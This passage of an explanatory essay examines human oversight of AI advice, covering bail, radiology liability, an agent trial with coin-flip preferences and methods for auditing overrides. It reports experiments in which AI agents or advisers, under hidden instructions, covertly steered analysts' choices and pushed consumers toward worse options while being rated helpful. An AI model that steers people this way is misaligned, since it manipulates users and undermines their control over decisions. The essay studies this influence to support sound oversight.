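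The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because Albright did not measure blame. Judges may instead have felt that the law expected them to comply, or decided that the legislature was right about how much risk to accept. Albright does give examples of the pressure. Some New York judges said in court that they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a defendant released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail didn't match the risk assessment.

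Kentucky's judges, however, kept disagreeing with the recommendation. They could override it by giving a pretrial officer a reason as short as "flight risk" over the phone. Judging by the figures, they still set money bail for more than half of the defendants it covered.

### How jurors judge a missed warning

Doctors may face similar pressure from malpractice suits. In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in two invented cases. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered brain damage; in the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient or family.

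| What jurors read | Brain bleed (652 jurors) | Lung cancer (682 jurors) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed something the AI had flagged than one who worked without AI, by 16.6 percentage points for the brain bleed and 13.5 for the cancer. When the AI also missed it, the radiologist got no clear benefit unless jurors learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it found nothing.

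The extra blame may be fair, since a radiologist who has been warned has more reason to look again. But jurors saw only cases in which the AI's warning was correct and the patient came to harm. Radiologists also get false alarms, and rejecting those spares patients unnecessary scans and worry. If radiologists are held liable for wrong rejections but rarely for unnecessary follow-up, their safest legal course is to act on every flag.

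In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and then harmed a patient. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), US experiments suggest that jurors are more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting AI advice, although legal scholars had warned that following unusual AI advice would increase a doctor's liability.

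These are all judgements of short written cases, so real trials may turn out differently. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that there are still few legal precedents. The experiments also don't show how much fear of blame changes what doctors do.

### Reducing the penalty for disagreement

Some evidence supports disclosing the AI's error rates. In the brain bleed case, telling jurors that half of the AI's flags were wrong removed the extra blame. In the lung cancer case, it lowered the share siding against the radiologist by only 5.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 136 jurors in each group. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein explaining that people often think of AI as "magic" until they hear that it makes errors. That doesn't fully explain why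 disclosing an error rate of only 1% also helped radiologists. Jurors may have concluded that if such a reliable AI missed the bleed, it must have been hard to see.

The share of an AI's flags that are wrong is a much better guide than its overall accuracy to whether a radiologist was careless to reject a flag. Suppose 5% of scans show a bleed, and an AI correctly classifies 95% of scans with a bleed and 95% of those without. Out of 2,000 scans, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags another 95, so half of its flags are wrong even though it is 95% accurate.

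Researchers have also tested having the radiologist read the scan twice. Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75% sided against the radiologist who read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% for one who read it both before and after. The extra reading reduced the blame but didn't help the patient, since both radiologists missed the bleed. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether it would also reduce liability when the AI misses something.

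Reading twice takes time, which many radiologists don't have. Protected time might help people check more carefully, but none of these studies tested it. Dell'Acqua's recruiters who used the weaker AI spent 50% longer on each application and were about 3 points more accurate than those with no AI, but the AI's advice may explain that gain. For a radiologist who reads 60 scans a day, 5 extra minutes per scan would add 5 hours. Spending the extra time only on scans where the radiologist and the AI disagree would add 30 minutes if there were 6 of them. That would make it easier for the radiologist to disagree, but it wouldn't catch errors on which they agree.

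A fairer liability rule would treat a reasoned override and a reasoned acceptance alike. A radiologist who rejects an AI flag because an old scan shows the same seemingly harmless mark has acted carefully, even in the rare case where the mark turns out to matter. Accepting the AI's all-clear without opening the scan is careless, even if the AI is usually right. The jury experiments didn't test such a rule, so it is uncertain whether jurors would apply it evenly once they knew a patient had been harmed.

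Bettelheim reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to disclose their products' limitations and performance data, which would make it easier to tell jurors the error rates. A shield that covered only doctors who followed the AI would increase the pressure to defer to it, so the shield should also cover doctors who had good reasons to reject the AI's advice.

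Employers can remove one source of pressure by not penalising staff for their override rates alone. There is no experimental evidence for this either, but simple arithmetic shows that the same override rate can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose two doctors each override 10% of an AI's yes-or-no recommendations. If the first is right in 80% of those overrides and the second in 20%, the first raises accuracy by 6 percentage points and the second lowers it by 6. Only a very high rate is a warning in itself, and even then the employer should find out which overrides are wrong, because penalising all overrides would discourage the correct ones too.

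## Auditing whether people really decide

An institution can log a person's approval of every decision without knowing whether that person affected any of them. It can test this by varying the AI's advice at random and checking whether the decisions change with it. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran such a trial in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026. They gave 50 data analysts an AI agent and used coin flips to choose which options the agent would favour.

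### Advice set by coin flip

The analysts had to judge an advisory service that a fictional farming cooperative offered its members. The board would extend the service to every farm if it raised productivity by about 3–4%, and otherwise end it. Each analyst spent roughly an hour on the data with Claude Code. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes the four choices they faced, each between two defensible options.

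| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how farms changed over time | Compare their levels, with statistical adjustments |
| Farms covered | Only those that had enrolled | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count for more |

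According to a Chinese account of the trial, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), each choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points. With a threshold of 3–4%, a shift that large could reverse the recommendation.

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coin flip for each choice decided which option an AI agent would argue for. The agent's hidden instructions also told it to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts were not told about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

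They chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, the figure would be about 50%. The effect of the coin is the difference between how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and how often they chose it when the agent favoured the other one:

86% − 14% = 72 percentage points

If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. The other 28% would have been the same however the coin landed, and half of those matched the agent's preference by chance.

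The agent stated its preference before the analyst did in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent also changed the minds of analysts who already had a view. When it disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

A fifth coin flip set whether the agent favoured extending the service or ending it. This shifted the final recommendation by 17 points, a smaller effect that could be chance (p = 0.069). The earlier flips seem to have mattered more. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's preferences on the four analytical choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A manager who checks only whether people agree with an AI's final recommendation could therefore miss most of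 its influence.

### What people say about their own decisions

Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory doesn't explain this. According to Cornelißen, analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their recommendation as the other analysts were.

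These answers don't show that the analysts were dishonest. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will usually give a reason for using that measure without saying where they heard it. An analyst might also have found the agent's argument convincing and so partly made the choice themselves. The 86% therefore includes both people who were persuaded and people who deferred, and the trial can't distinguish them. But an auditor who read only the written explanations would find sensible reasons and hardly any sign that a coin flip had determined most of the choices.

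People also misjudge what influences their decisions when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property's features and their professional judgement.

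A record of the conversation with the AI is better evidence than a survey. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to judge who had made each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. The classifier attributed to people about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. But transcripts have a weakness similar to that of surveys. A transcript can show who chose yield per hectare as the measure, but not whether the same person would have chosen yield per unit of cost if the agent had argued for it.

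### Influence is not the same as error

The 86% is not an error rate, because both options were defensible. An analyst with no strong view may have lost nothing by following the agent. The trial therefore can't show whether these analysts would have noticed a wrong recommendation. The results from physicians who received deliberately flawed diagnoses are better evidence on that question.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues. Its 233 participants rated options such as fitness trackers before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an option the researchers had designed to be worse. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and most participants still called them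 helpful. Asking staff whether they find an AI useful is therefore a poor way to discover that it is misleading them.

AI influence can do harm even when no single choice is wrong. In *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics*, 146 research teams estimated the same causal effect and got substantially different answers, often differing by about as much as the uncertainty from a limited sample. Readers can tell from such disagreement that the result depends on the analysts' choices. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran their agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams relied on that agent, a board might think it had ten independent opinions when it had little more than one.

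### The analysts who worked without the agent

Taking the agent away might restore the analysts' control, but it could also make their work worse. Another 11 analysts did the task without it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The analysts without the agent also took longer, a median of 90 minutes compared with 65.

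Those percentages correspond to 6 of the 11 analysts and 3 of the 50. Chance alone can't plausibly explain the gap, but the 11 had chosen to work without the agent and may have differed from the others in skill, effort or familiarity with modern tools. The comparison therefore suggests that the agent prevented mistakes, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how many. This is consistent with the main result, because an agent can write better code than the analyst and still make choices that the analyst should have made.

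The trial has other limits. The agent had instructions to take a side, which may have made it more persistent than an ordinary one. The trial used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. A 72-point effect is still unlikely to be an accident, but it could be much smaller for a doctor or judge who has handled thousands of similar cases.

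### What real authority requires

Legal standards for human involvement don't specify exactly what an institution should check. The institution can work this out by asking what could stop someone with the formal right to decide from using it.

To really decide, a person needs information beyond the recommendation itself. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents* gives the example of a scientist who hands data analysis to an agent and needs to know which methods it used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. Someone who sees only the result has little basis for accepting or rejecting it.

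The person must be competent enough to recognise a bad recommendation. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent on a data science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they finished less of the test. But competence isn't sufficient, since neither research experience nor education reliably protected the analysts in Anthropic's trial.

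**Time.** Suppose a loan officer has to decide 60 applications in an eight-hour day. If reading a file properly takes 20 minutes, the officer can read at most 24. The other 36 decisions rest on the recommendation, even if the officer is formally the one who decides.

An officer who spots an error has no real power to change the result if the refusal letter has already gone out or a manager reverses every override.

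**Decisions that vary with the person's reasons.** Someone can have all of the above and still approve whatever the AI proposes. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) helps describe what is missing in that case. The paper, which discusses autonomous weapons and self-driving cars, proposes two conditions that a system must meet to be under meaningful human control. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it (the tracking condition). Its results must also always be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or operating it (the tracing condition).

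For a lender, the "system" includes both the AI and the loan officer. If the lender's policy is to disregard debts caused by identity theft, proof of such a theft in the file should change the decision. If only the AI's recommendation changes, the decision in a clear case should stay the same. The decision should respond only to reasons relevant to the job. A decision that changes because the officer dislikes the applicant's accent also depends on a person, but that kind of control should not be preserved.

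The analysts' choices changed with the coin, which suggests that they were not really deciding but does not prove it, because an analyst whose reasons were evenly balanced had no basis for preferring either option. The board had never defined productivity, though it may have preferred one definition. An analyst who noticed that the definition was still open could have asked the board, which had the right to set the goal. An analyst who accepted the agent's suggestion without noticing also deprived the board of that right.

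A signature alone isn't enough to trace a result to a responsible person. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven want the result to lead back to somebody who understands what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. An analyst who can't say what the alternatives were, or how they would have changed the answer, doesn't fit that description well. Turner suggests a similar standard for anyone who puts their name on an analysis.

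Tracking doesn't require a person to approve each case, because an automatic system can respond to the reasons of whoever set its goal and threshold.

### What the measures can and cannot show

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Let a be the AI's accuracy, c the share of its errors that people override and f the share of its correct answers that they override. Then

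override rate = (1 − a)c + af

Many combinations of accuracy and scrutiny give the same rate. In the two offices below, nobody ever overrides a correct answer.

| Per 1,000 recommendations | AI errors | Errors overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% accurate AI, careful reviewers | 10 | 10 | 1% | 0 |
| 90% accurate AI, hardly any checking | 100 | 10 | 1% | 90 |

A low override rate can mean that the AI is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking its recommendations. A high rate doesn't prove that reviewers are using their own judgment either, since they could reject every tenth recommendation without reading it.

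Override precision shows how often people were right when they disagreed with the AI, but not how many of its errors they accepted. Someone who makes one override a year and gets it right has a precision of 100%. Precision also falls as the AI improves, even if the person's skill stays the same. The reviewer introduced at the start is right in 30% of her overrides when the AI is 90% accurate. If the AI were 99% accurate, she would be right in only about 4%.

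An institution can measure how many errors people catch by planting some. It takes closed cases with known answers, attaches wrong recommendations to them and mixes them into the ordinary queue, without letting the results affect anyone. It must also include test cases with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score. The main weakness is that planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Reviewers may also become more careful if they know a test is under way, so the institution should tell them that test cases appear all year rather than announce a test week.

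If people record a judgement before seeing the advice, the institution can count how often they change it afterwards. A change isn't necessarily bad, because the advice may be right, and some people would have changed their minds without it. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) found in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* that scientists' ratings of research ideas can change over time. The institution therefore needs a comparison group that judges the same cases twice without advice. If 30% of people switch after seeing contrary advice and 10% switch on a second look alone, the advice accounts for about 20 percentage points. Asking for a first judgement may also make people more independent than usual, so the test could understate the AI's normal influence.

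Time spent is useful mainly for showing that a case wasn't properly reviewed, since nobody can read a 20-page file in ten seconds. But a file can stay open through lunch, and an expert may need very little time for a simple case. The recruiters who worked with a weaker AI spent longer on each application, but it isn't clear that they examined more of its details.

Randomly varying the advice, as in Anthropic's trial, is the most direct test of whether the advice determines the decision. An institution can do this with closed cases, or with live choices where both options are acceptable. It can't ethically do this with live bail or medical decisions, where one of the options may harm somebody. A large effect needs careful interpretation, because people who have good reason to trust an AI will follow random advice if they don't know it is random. Someone who ignores the AI completely will show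 no effect but may make worse decisions.

The test is more informative if the institution also varies a relevant fact. For example, reviewers could judge closed loan files in four versions, with or without proof of identity theft, and with a recommendation to grant or refuse.

| Share who grant the loan | AI recommends refusal | AI recommends granting |
|---|---|---|
| No proof of theft | 10% | 70% |
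| Proof of theft | 20% | 80% |

Here the recommendation changes the outcome by 60 points and the proof of theft by only 10, although the lender's policy makes the proof decisive. The reviewers have the right to decide these cases, but the recommendation determines the outcome in most of them. If the two effects were reversed, the lender would have good evidence that the reviewers had real authority, at least for that fact.

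### A worked audit

Suppose a benefits office audits 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about payment eligibility. Staff overrode the AI in 30 of them. Independent experts, who don't know which answer came from the AI, find that staff were right in 12 of the 30 and the AI in the other 18. The office also planted 40 closed cases with wrong AI recommendations in the staff's workload, and staff caught 10 of the errors.

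| Measure | Result | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | – |
| Override precision | 12 of 30, or 40% | 22–58% |
| Effect of the overrides | 12 − 18 = −6 correct decisions | – |
| Planted errors caught | 10 of 40, or 25% | 12–38% |

The interval for planted errors comes from the usual approximation:

0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/40) = 0.25 ± 0.13

Even at the top of that range, staff would miss more than 60% of errors like these. If only a few people handled the 40 cases, the true uncertainty is larger, because one careless reviewer could account for many of the misses.

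The overrides left the office with 6 fewer correct decisions, but it is less certain that future overrides will also reduce accuracy, since the plausible range for precision includes 50%. The calculation also treats a wrong override and wrongly following the AI as equally bad. If a wrong override does less than two thirds as much harm, the 12 good overrides outweigh the 18 bad ones.

The two parts of the audit together give a rough estimate of how many AI errors staff missed in the real cases. If staff catch real errors at the same 25% rate as planted ones, their 12 correct overrides imply about 12/0.25 = 48 AI errors, of which they missed 36. Using the 12–38% interval for the catch rate, the number missed could be about 19 to 91. The estimate depends on how realistic the planted errors are, but it shifts the priority from preventing bad overrides to catching more errors. Banning overrides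 would gain 6 correct decisions, while doubling the share of errors that staff catch would gain 12, provided they rejected no more correct recommendations than before.

The office should therefore find out why staff missed 30 of the planted errors. It can give those cases to similar staff without the AI's recommendation and with no time limit. If this second group gets most of them right, the problem is probably time pressure or the influence of the advice, and the office could send staff fewer cases, selecting the doubtful ones. If the second group also gets them wrong, staff need better information or training. The office should also ask whether anyone noticed an error and let it stand, which would suggest that they feared blame or thought an override would change nothing. Until staff catch more errors, the office shouldn't describe their review as a safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

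The office should also read the reasons given for the 30 overrides before restricting overrides. Although 40% were right overall, some kinds may have been mostly right, such as those based on a fact the AI lacked. If those were mostly right, the office could require such a fact for every override, try the rule for a few months and check the results again.

Several more pieces of data would make the audit much stronger:

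- **Accepted decisions.** Nobody has checked the 970 cases in which staff agreed with the AI. If independent experts reviewed a random 200, they would find about 7 errors if the estimate of 36 is right, and could measure the error rate to within about 2.6 percentage points.
- **Test cases with correct advice.** These would show whether staff who catch more errors are judging better or just rejecting more.
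- **More planted errors.** Measuring detection to within 5 points, instead of 13, would take about 290 cases.
- **More overrides.** If precision stays at 40%, the office needs about 92 overrides to be reasonably sure that it is below 50%. At the present rate, that means about 3,100 decisions.
- **Randomly varied advice and facts.** A set of closed files in different versions would show whether the 970 agreements reflect the staff's own judgement, which neither the override log nor the planted errors can establish.

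After making changes, the office should repeat the test with new cases. If it hopes to raise the share of planted errors caught from 25% to 50%, each test needs about 58 planted errors to give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, so the original 40 were slightly too few.
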